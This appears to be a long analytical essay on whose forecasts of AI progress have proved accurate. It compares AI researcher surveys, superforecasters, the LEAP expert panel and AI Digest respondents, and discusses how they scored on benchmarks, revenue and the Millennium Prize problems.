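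Neither years in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect on researchers' forecasts of when HLMI would arrive, although the groups had only 36 to 65 people, too few to reveal a modest difference. Where researchers had taken their first degree mattered much more, with those who had studied in Asia expecting HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. A general attitude to technology could explain this gap better than knowledge of AI, unless researchers trained in Asia have seen evidence that the others haven't.

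Researchers also disagree when they are interviewed at length. The 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 agreed on the next few steps, in which AI agents go from assisting AI developers to developing AI themselves, but their predictions diverged after that. They had thought about the subject, since 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

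So Karnofsky was right about most of the people in these surveys when it comes to dates. That doesn't mean a smaller group who had thought harder would have given better dates, or even similar ones.

### Tasks that AI could already do

Between 2016 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier, but the dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that appeared in both rounds moved later. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so one would expect the dates to move together. A researcher could reconcile the forecasts by saying that the hardest tasks now look easier and the easy ones harder, but few are likely to have had that in mind.

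AI could already do some of the tasks when researchers forecast when they would become feasible. One was to write short, readable Python code for an algorithm like quicksort, a standard method of sorting a list. By October 2023, programmers were getting such code from ChatGPT every day. Another was to write a high-school history essay that would earn a good grade and pass a plagiarism check. For both tasks, the researchers' pooled forecasts still put a 50% chance of feasibility at a future date. The survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year, so a task could qualify even without a finished product.

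Part of this comes from the method. Grace and colleagues kept every task from the 2016 survey, whether or not they thought AI could already do it, and the curves they fitted start on the day of the survey, so no task could get a date in the past. The Python task was also stricter than it looks, because the system was to receive only a description of a sorted list and some examples of quicksort sorting lists, whereas chatbots have been trained on thousands of quicksort programs. A careful respondent could have answered "not yet" for that reason, but someone estimating dates for four tasks in a few minutes probably wasn't reading that closely.

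### The critics, and Grace's replies

Critics of the survey have focused on its questions about extinction, but most of their objections also apply to its questions about dates. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the team framed the extinction questions and pointed to effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Grace replied to the main complaints in AI Impacts' FAQ in October 2025.

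One complaint is that the survey overrepresents the team's contacts, or people who already worry about AI. Grace answers that the team wrote to everyone it could reach at the six venues and didn't pick experts. She thinks AI safety researchers probably do respond more often, but are too few to matter. Her answer doesn't address selection into the profession, which Sarma and colleagues worry about. People who expect AI to go far are more likely to choose a career in it, and no way of inviting AI researchers can correct for that.

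Grace points out that most of the 85% who didn't respond couldn't have known what the questions were. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 15% left without answering anything, and 95% of the rest reached the end. In 2022 she tried sending invitations under different logos, including that of an institute known for its warnings about AI, and the response rate hardly changed. Her team also compared 589 people who hadn't responded with 369 who had, and found that women and highly cited researchers were underrepresented. People educated in Asia were also underrepresented, which would make the published date for HLMI slightly too late.

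These checks are better than most surveys can offer, but they are more convincing about risk than about dates. The invitation to discuss the future of AI progress doesn't mention the questions about extinction, but it does make clear that the survey asks for predictions, so a researcher who thinks predictions are silly can ignore it. Grace knows of a few people who avoid the survey because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that they make up about 10% of those who don't respond, though she doubts that there are so many.

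The team also found that people in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Most such characteristics had no clear link to the dates people gave in 2023, but they may matter more now. In Sacher and colleagues' October 2026 survey, more than half of Anthropic's staff thought that by 2030 AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work. Only 5% of US workers thought the same about their own.

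Some critics suspect that the survey's funders shaped it. The 2022 and 2023 rounds received money from Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-led when he wrote his essay, and from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. She adds that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then put the bias back in. A stronger defence is that outsiders can check the analysis. The team registered its analysis of the 2023 round in advance and published the anonymised answers, and *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (Weinstein-Raun, 2024) provides open-source code for repeating the analysis. Published data still can't rule out that a funder influenced which questions the team asked.

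The last complaint is that researchers aren't used to stating probabilities. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave chances of extinction from AI that were nearly a million times lower after they saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that this explains her results. Someone who believed the chance was one in a million and felt obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would type 5. That seems right for extinction, but the answers about dates suggest that some respondents did have trouble with probabilities. About 200 of some 2,750 gave at least one milestone a lower chance of having happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible, and the team had to discard those answers.

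Grace mostly agrees with the critics about accuracy. She names experts' "inconsistent and unreliable" predictions first among the survey's most serious weaknesses, and she wants readers to treat the numbers as rough estimates.

### A survey that didn't ask for dates

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London say they think it was a mistake to ask researchers for forecasts at all. They object that Grace's team treated researchers as having privileged access to the future, which hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. The University College London team's own survey, from the summer of 2024, asked researchers about their worries and opinions.

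| | Grace and colleagues, 2023 | O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 20,066 authors at six venues | 99,516 authors of AI preprints |
| Payment | $50 | None |
| Opened or started | 3,270 (16%) | 7,595 (8%) |
| Finished | 2,650 (13%) | 5,318 (5%) |
| Included in the results | 2,778 | 4,260 |

The percentages are based on every address the teams wrote to, including those that didn't work. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey, while Grace puts it at 4%, counting only those in the final analysis. Both figures are right. Grace also criticizes the team for not explaining how it chose its population and for throwing out a fifth of the completed surveys. In the 2026 paper, the team explains that it drew names at random from a list of 165,226 authors and kept only people who had ticked the consent form. Still, Grace's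 survey had the higher response rate on any fair comparison, and her team did more to find out who was missing.

Surveys that don't ask for forecasts have a drawback too, because their answers can be vague. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 51% of researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The survey didn't define AGI or mention a date, so someone who expects it in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2300 would both have agreed. A probability for a fixed year may be badly thought out, but at least it is clear what would count against it.

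The team's best-known result is that only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. This is consistent with Grace's median of 5% for extinction or a similar outcome, because a researcher can give a disaster a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which she sees every day.

### What poor dates are still good for

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article by the London team, argues that researchers' views are useful for what they reveal about the people who steer the technology, rather than as predictions. Grace makes a similar point about her own survey. People used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about it threatening humanity, which would have been a good reason not to worry. Even very rough survey answers were enough to disprove that claim.

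Rough answers can also be enough to check claims about when researchers expect human-level AI. In 2023, the averaged forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, and individual answers were spread widely on both sides. A minister who heard that AI researchers all expect human-level AI within five years, or that they consider it a fantasy for the next century, could reject either claim. She still wouldn't know when HLMI will arrive, but she could stop planning as if the experts agree.

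A future survey round could test how much of the disagreement between the two main dates comes from inattention. The team could ask a few hundred people about both HLMI and full automation, show them their two answers side by side, and pay them for an hour to reconcile them. If most of them gave up the later date, the HLMI date of 2047 would be more credible than it is now, whereas giving up the earlier one would suggest that the widely quoted 2047 figure is wrong.

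## Whose forecasts of AI progress have been closest to what happened?

Nobody can yet score forecasts of when HLMI will arrive, but some forecasts of nearer events, such as test scores, company revenue and mathematical proofs, can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute began the most useful comparison in June 2022, when its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The tournament ended in October, a month before ChatGPT came out. By mid-2025, the institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions.

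### Four surprises in AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to each of four AI results. The last column is the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
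| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off every time. A probability of 24.6% implies that about one of the four outcomes would happen, but all four did.

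For the Olympiad, the experts' Brier score was $(0.086 - 1)^2 \approx 0.84$ and the superforecasters' was $(0.023 - 1)^2 \approx 0.95$. These scores are close to each other and to 1, the worst possible score. But the experts gave the outcome 3.7 times as much probability, and this ratio is a better guide to how much the result should change anyone's mind. Someone who initially thought the two groups equally likely to have the right probabilities should have put 79% on the experts after the Olympiad.

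It is tempting to do the same with the other three results and multiply the ratios:

$$2.3 \times 3.5 \times 2.2 \times 3.7 \approx 65$$

Odds of 65 to 1 are too high, because multiplying is valid only if the four results are independent, and all of them depended on how quickly language models improved. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that models will soon get much better at reasoning, and expects all four results if they do and none if they don't. She will give each result a 10% chance, and all four together 10% as well, whereas multiplying would give one in ten thousand. In that extreme case the four results count as one, and the odds in the experts' favour are only between 2 and 4 to 1. The true odds are somewhere between that and 65 to 1, probably towards the lower end.

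A domain expert on AI may also have studied the subject for years without training a model, so the tournament doesn't directly test how well people who build AI forecast its progress. Sarma and colleagues describe a more direct test. From 2021 to 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of scores on MATH and other benchmarks. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and the real scores fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". By the second year, the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

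Both groups had seen the same first-year results, so feedback alone can't explain why only one improved. Perhaps the researchers understood why the scores had risen and could tell the causes would continue. Forecasting benchmarks meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for learning much better than forecasting the arrival of AGI does, because new scores come out frequently.

### Hydrogen, carbon capture and the rest of the tournament

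The superforecasters and the domain experts were almost equally accurate over all the resolved questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small for the Forecasting Research Institute to rule out chance.

The experts lost some of their advantage on green technology, where both groups were too optimistic but the superforecasters were closer. The experts had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters had expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air that year, the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. These were 60 and 32 times the actual figure of 0.01 million.

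The domain experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, and were closer on the Olympiad but further off on hydrogen. This makes their success on AI less impressive, because specialists may tend to believe in the technology they study, and in AI that belief happened to be right. Skill may also have contributed, since Steinhardt's researchers became better calibrated in the second year, which is hard to explain by enthusiasm alone.

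Equal accuracy over all the questions is also weaker evidence about skill at forecasting AI than it seems. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly, and almost any sensible person does well on those. Individual forecasters failed to beat either of the two simple algorithms the institute compared them with, one that assumed nothing would change and another that continued the current trend. Assuming no change would have done very badly on MATH or the Olympiad, but few of the 38 questions were like that.

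A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant on accuracy, roughly level with the bottom 3% of participants. When the institute took the median of the participants' forecasts, accuracy rose by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups, but even these pooled forecasts didn't outperform trend extrapolation.

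This result supports Karnofsky's method more than any profession's claim to special insight. His sources rely heavily on trends in computing costs, research effort and economic growth, which anyone with the data can extrapolate. But forecasters still need something measurable to extrapolate, and they have to choose which trend matters. They can't learn how much computation it takes to automate a hospital by extrapolating the price of computation.

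### A year of forecasts from people who expected AI soon

Few of the tournament's forecasters thought AGI was close. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI and surveys people about its progress, attracted many who did when it recruited forecasters through X and its newsletter. Epoch AI analysed how accurate the respondents' forecasts for 2025 were, in an article written with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Of the 421 respondents, 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

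These are the main questions, with starting values that include the scores of OpenAI's o3 model where Epoch gives them:

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; a human expert baseline scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
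| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technological advancement the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. Two were almost exact and two more were within 13 percentage points. Only the Cybench forecast was far off, partly because respondents thought companies would avoid advertising a model's skill at hacking. But some respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above the estimated maximum of about 1.82, apparently without noticing that the scores had a limit.

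Their forecasts of dangerous capabilities were less accurate. The AI Digest had asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk from its models in several areas. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The average Brier score is

$$\frac{0.4^2 + 0.35^2 + 0.7^2}{3} \approx 0.26$$

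which is slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by, but it is striking that people so worried about AI underestimated how much it could help someone make a weapon.

Respondents also expected revenue of barely half the real figure. Part of the error came from the starting value, which was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $6.4 billion at an annual rate. Many respondents said they expected revenue to double or triple each year, but even tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, far below the $30.4 billion the companies reached. Public concern about technology, however, rose much less than respondents expected.

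Errors on the benchmarks may have been small partly because a score can't go above 100%. A forecast that starts at 72% can be at most 28 points too low, while revenue has no ceiling. The respondents also had less data on revenue, and Epoch recommends collecting more measurements of AI's effects in the real world.

In the survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. The survey therefore doesn't support the claim that people who expect AI soon understand it best. Nobody put the same questions to a comparable group of economists or superforecasters, so we can't tell whether they would have done worse than the respondents.

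### Forecasts that the panel has already seen overtaken

*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025 with its standing Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

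That sounds worse than it was, because the set had only 15 problems. A commenter on the institute's article points out that the leading models had each solved one problem before GPT-5.2 solved five. Since 14% is about two problems and 33% is five, three more solutions were enough to move the result from the forecast for 2026 to the one for 2030. Later sets may also be harder. However, the institute says the question can't now resolve below 33%, so the experts' 2026 median was certainly too low.

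METR's time horizon is a smoother measure. It tracks the longest software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how many hours they take a human expert. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a task the best model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, when the best so far was an hour and a half. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That passed the public's median and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

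The groups disagreed more about when a model would manage tasks of eight hours or longer at the same success rate. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the public 2037. On this question the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, the reverse of the 2022 tournament. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, estimate that METR's horizons grow between fourfold and tenfold a year. Even at the fourfold rate, models would go from about three hours in May to eight hours in early 2027. All three medians therefore look late unless progress slows.

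A panel's first visible errors will tend to be underestimates, though, even if it overestimates just as often. If a forecast for 2030 is too low, events can overtake it in 2026, but if it is too high, nobody can be sure until 2030. This is less of a problem for the 2022 tournament. Many of its questions had fixed dates that have now passed, and its participants still underestimated AI.

### The Millennium Prize problems

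In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's 277 responding experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, another. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' medians. The last column shows the forecasts of one superforecaster, Dan Mayland, who also works on the panel.

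| By the end of | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Mayland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3–20% | 2% |
| 2030 | 20% | 10–50% | 40% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30–81% | 80% |

Expertise made almost no difference to the medians. For 2030, the experts' median was 20.4% and the superforecasters' was 20.5%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The public gave similar answers, as did experts in computer science, industry, economics and policy.

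On 8 September 2026, a week short of a year after the survey closed, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, and that the mathematicians who coordinated the agents didn't contribute expertise on the subject. On 20 November, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result on the same problem, and Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) explains that the Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on it and confirmed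 it the next day.

Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem that needs unpredictable insight rather than predictable grind. The Navier–Stokes result looks like a mixture of the two. It took ten thousand agents 88 hours, or about a hundred years of continuous work, and the computing and electricity cost an estimated $10 million or more. If companies can now buy some of the insight that research needs, forecasters may be able to treat more of AI's future as grind. But forecasters can know that money will solve a problem without knowing in advance how much it will take, and few of them expected this result.

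Even after September, people were slow to revise their dates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, observed that a week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, forecasters still expected the proof in 2035 (quoted in Zvi, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He doesn't name the forecasters in the quoted remark. The median date on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, but only 17 people had answered, and they were forecasting when an AI working independently would have its proof published in a peer-reviewed journal.

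### Was the panel wrong about the mathematics or the paperwork?

LEAP's question resolves only after "credible reports" from the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI found the solution, or that people found it with substantial help from AI. Help counts as substantial if at least three of five specialists agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that the solvers probably couldn't have done it without AI.

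Mayland took this to mean that the problem had to count as solved under Clay's prize rules, which require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. For the Poincaré conjecture, the wait was more than seven years. A solution would have had to be published by the end of 2025 to qualify by the end of 2027, so he put the chance at 2% however good AI became. LEAP reports that many others who gave low forecasts reasoned the same way.

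The question doesn't require anyone to win a prize, so it can be read more loosely. In September, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said the problem "has apparently been settled". On 4 December, the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement of a formally verified Riemann proof "a moment of enormous historic significance". But the institute also expects a long struggle to understand the proof, and says it still won't rush its evaluation.

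The scores depend entirely on which reading the Forecasting Research Institute adopts:

| Forecast | Brier score if yes | Brier score if no |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert, by 2027 (10%) | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Mayland, by 2027 (2%) | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| Median expert, by 2030 (20%) | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Mayland, by 2030 (40%) | 0.36 | 0.16 |

On the strict reading, the experts' 2027 forecast will score very well, even though they may have had no idea that AI was about to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A two-year wait from late 2026 ends in late 2028, so the 2030 question could still resolve as yes, but a delay as long as the one after the Poincaré proof would last until 2033. The reasons the panelists gave are better evidence of how well they understood AI than their eventual score.

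Many of those reasons were about mathematics. One domain expert wrote that current AI didn't seem able to do this sort of creative work at all. Others thought it would take a new kind of system, or pointed out that a Millennium problem can take a whole career, compared with an afternoon for an Olympiad problem. One expert cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems, fifteen months before OpenAI had a solution.

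Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had come much closer. In January 2025 he said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might do it within a year or 18 months. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. A rival company produced the first solution 20 months after he spoke. Panelists with high forecasts often cited his statement, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk.

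Mayland called Hassabis's claim the biggest influence on his forecast. He considered whether Hassabis was "a serious person" or was exaggerating, and decided the claim deserved some weight, which is partly why his 2030 figure was twice the median. Hassabis was a chief executive with an obvious interest in impressing people, and he was talking about something he was trying to bring about. Even so, anyone who had discounted his claim for that reason would have been less accurate. This is only one claim, and people remember it because something like it came true. But it suggests that a good way to use builders' statements is for someone with no stake in them to judge each one, as Mayland did, instead of accepting or ignoring them all.

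### Does accuracy on near questions carry over to distant ones?

If the best short-term forecasters agreed about the distant future, everyone else would have some reason to adopt their view. To see whether they did, the Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants in the 2022 tournament into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and the accurate forecasters disagreed with each other about as much as the inaccurate ones did.

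This means a reader can't use the tournament's scores to choose between high and low estimates of risk. Short-term accuracy may still help with long-term forecasting, but nobody can check that yet for forecasts about 2100. The estimates were also about the chance of catastrophe, not when AGI will arrive, and someone could think AGI will come very soon and go well.

Noise could also hide a real relationship. If a person's score on one set of questions would differ a lot from their score on a similar set, the scores are a poor measure of skill, and any correlation with skill will look weaker than it is:

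$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

Reliability here is the correlation between people's scores on two such sets of questions. If the true correlation between skill and views on risk were 0.3 and the reliability were 0.25, the observed correlation would be about 0.15, which is roughly the smallest detectable with 169 people. With 38 questions, few of them about AI, the tournament could easily have missed a modest relationship, though it would probably have found a strong one.

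Skill at forecasting benchmarks may also not carry over to forecasting transformation, because forecasters can agree on the trend but disagree about what level of ability transformation requires. Suppose two people expect an index of AI ability, now at 100, to rise by 10 points a year. One thinks AI will be able to automate research at 120, which is two years away, and the other thinks it will take 300, which is twenty years away. If the index reaches 110 next year, both will have been exactly right. That result has a likelihood ratio of 1, in the terms Goldman used for agreement between experts, so their scores won't help anyone choose between them.

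Epoch AI describes a disagreement between Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, who at the time argued publicly for timelines of several decades. One crucial difference was how much they thought benchmarks reveal about progress towards HLMI. People can disagree about this with a benchmark like RE-Bench because its problems have clear goals and quick feedback, whereas researchers at an AI company work with millions of lines of code and many unfinished experiments at once. A model can therefore beat the human baseline on RE-Bench without being able to do those researchers' jobs.

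Revenue tests usefulness more directly, because customers have to pay. Patel has said that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as those with long timelines predict. Epoch thinks the AI Digest results largely support him, except that revenue grew faster than even a very optimistic group expected, which is evidence for faster adoption. Yet $30.4 billion is about 0.06% of the $50 trillion or more that Patel says employers pay people each year, so even if revenue again reached twice the forecast, people would still do nearly all of the world's work.

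Small errors in a growth rate also compound over longer forecasts. Someone who underestimates a yearly growth factor by a sixth will be a sixth too low after one year, which looks quite accurate. If they make the same error every year for ten years, the real value will be more than six times the forecast. BP's and the IEA's solar projections went wrong in much this way, and a good score on the first year would not have revealed the problem.

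### What 2030 will settle

Many of the tournament's remaining questions resolve in 2030. The most direct one is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the domain experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

If Bostrom says yes, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability the superforecasters did, which should greatly raise our trust in them on this subject. If he doesn't, our trust in either group should hardly change, because the superforecasters will have given that outcome 99% and the experts 91%, a ratio of less than 1.1. Their Brier scores would be 0.0001 and 0.0081, both nearly perfect. The absence of AGI in 2030 would be stronger evidence against the AI Digest's respondents. Someone who gave HLMI a 50% chance by then would have given its absence 50%, about half the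 99% given by someone who used the superforecasters' figure of 1%.

One philosopher's opinion is an unreliable way to settle a question about the whole economy, since he might use a stricter or looser definition than the forecasters had in mind. Other questions due in 2030 rely on official statistics, such as US spending on computer research and development, the share of US output that comes from software and information services, and the share of people in the OECD's mostly rich member countries who have a job or are looking for one. The last of these comes closest to measuring transformation, because it should fall if machines take over most work and people stop looking for jobs. But it also falls when populations age, so both sides could say they had expected a small drop.

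## Who else can be asked, and how should conflicting forecasts be weighed?

Research funders and lawmakers can't wait until 2030 to decide whom to listen to. Besides the people who build AI, they could ask superforecasters, economists, people who model AI timelines for a living or, more recently, AI forecasting systems.

### Superforecasters

Most superforecasters earned the title in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. They had to finish a year of the tournament in the top 2% for accuracy, or do very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*). Researchers later found that superforecasters stayed accurate for several years, so they weren't just lucky. Most of them also have nothing to gain from forecasting an early or a late date for AGI.

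Superforecasters know less about the technology than AI experts, though, and this has hurt their forecasts about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts expected too little progress over the previous 18 months, and that superforecasters expected even less. Their usual method may also be partly to blame. They start from how often similar things have happened before, which works well for elections and coups because these have many precedents. For AGI they have to choose between loose analogies such as electricity and the internet, and the forecast depends largely on which they choose.

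### A panel with several professions

The LEAP panel puts the same questions to superforecasters and to several kinds of expert. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, these were its members in the first few months:

| Group | Members | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 are professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions |
| AI industry | 76 | 20 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
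| Economists | 68 | 54 are professors |
| AI policy researchers | 119 | Brookings, RAND, Epoch AI, GovAI and others |
| Superforecasters | 60 | Accurate in earlier geopolitical tournaments |
| General public | About 1,400 | Mostly keen participants in earlier studies, weighted to match the US population |

The institute sends the panel new questions every month and repeats some old ones to see whether people have changed their minds. Panelists give probabilities for outcomes that someone can later check. They also explain their reasoning, and wrote 1.7 million words of it in the first three rounds. But the institute decides who counts as an expert. Policy researchers make up more than a third of the 339 experts, and some of their employers, such as Epoch AI, exist largely to study where AI is heading.

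In the round from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median AGI date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. These dates are conditional on most panelists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which both groups gave an 80% chance.

In the same round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked more directly about transformative AI by having forecasters judge where AI's impact by 2040 would rank on the Technological Richter Scale. The statistician Nate Silver devised this scale to compare technologies, and it puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance, or about 35% for an impact on the scale of agriculture or larger. Superforecasters gave the two levels a total of 31.5%.

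This is hard to reconcile with the panel's dates for AGI, which imply only about a 20% chance by 2039. Part of the difference may be that the 35% is an average, which a few very high answers can pull up, whereas the AGI figures are medians. Some panelists may also think AI could transform society before it outperforms top professionals in every desk job. Or they may have had a smaller change in mind, since the institute also gives the printing press as an example of level 9.

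Superforecasters have changed their minds more than experts have. Among people who answered this question in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average expected level rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the gap between the groups. The superforecasters may have learned from having underestimated AI, or moved towards what experts were saying, but we can't tell which from the averages.

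The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a later round, which ran until 10 June and asked about catastrophes rather than AGI dates. One question still matters for timelines because it was about government restrictions that would delay deployment. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, but this didn't count because the models had already been released.

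The panel's AGI dates are therefore from the spring, before AI solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. They may well be earlier now.

### Do the professions disagree?

The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts from computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, two groups at a time, on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. This gives little support to the common assumption that economists are sceptical about AI and engineers at AI companies are optimistic.

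With around 70 people in most groups and wide disagreement within each, the comparison can miss a moderate difference, but it would probably have detected a large one that appeared across many questions. Superforecasters differed from the experts somewhat more. On 69% of the forecasts the institute couldn't distinguish the two groups, on 26% the superforecasters expected less progress, and on 4% they expected more. For example, the median expert thought self-driving cars would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, and the median superforecaster thought 8%.

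This is a difficulty for Karnofsky's view. The panel's computer scientists gave much the same median forecasts as the full panel. But they also disagreed with each other, and knowing their profession doesn't help us decide which of them to believe. A quarter of the panel's experts expect AI-discovered drugs to make up at least 50% of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, and another quarter expect 10% or less. The institute doesn't yet know what divides them, and plans to look for schools of thought that cut across professions.

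### Forecasting a vote

The institute misreported one of the panel's best-known numbers. Its first report said the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, meaning AI that could outcompete any human software engineer and compress years of research into days or weeks. The institute had actually asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" over "slow" or "moderate" as the best description of progress. Effective Altruism Forum user Yarrow Bouchard noticed the problem, and titotal, a pseudonymous writer there, worked out why it matters.

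Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She also thinks most panelists would recognise it 90% of the time if it happened, and would wrongly announce it 20% of the time if it didn't. Her probability that the panel will vote for "rapid" is then

$$0.23 \times 0.9 + 0.77 \times 0.2 \approx 0.36$$

which is well above her probability that progress will be rapid. The percentage of panelists who will vote that way is a different quantity again, and isn't a probability at all. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to say "rapid", simply because panels never agree about anything.

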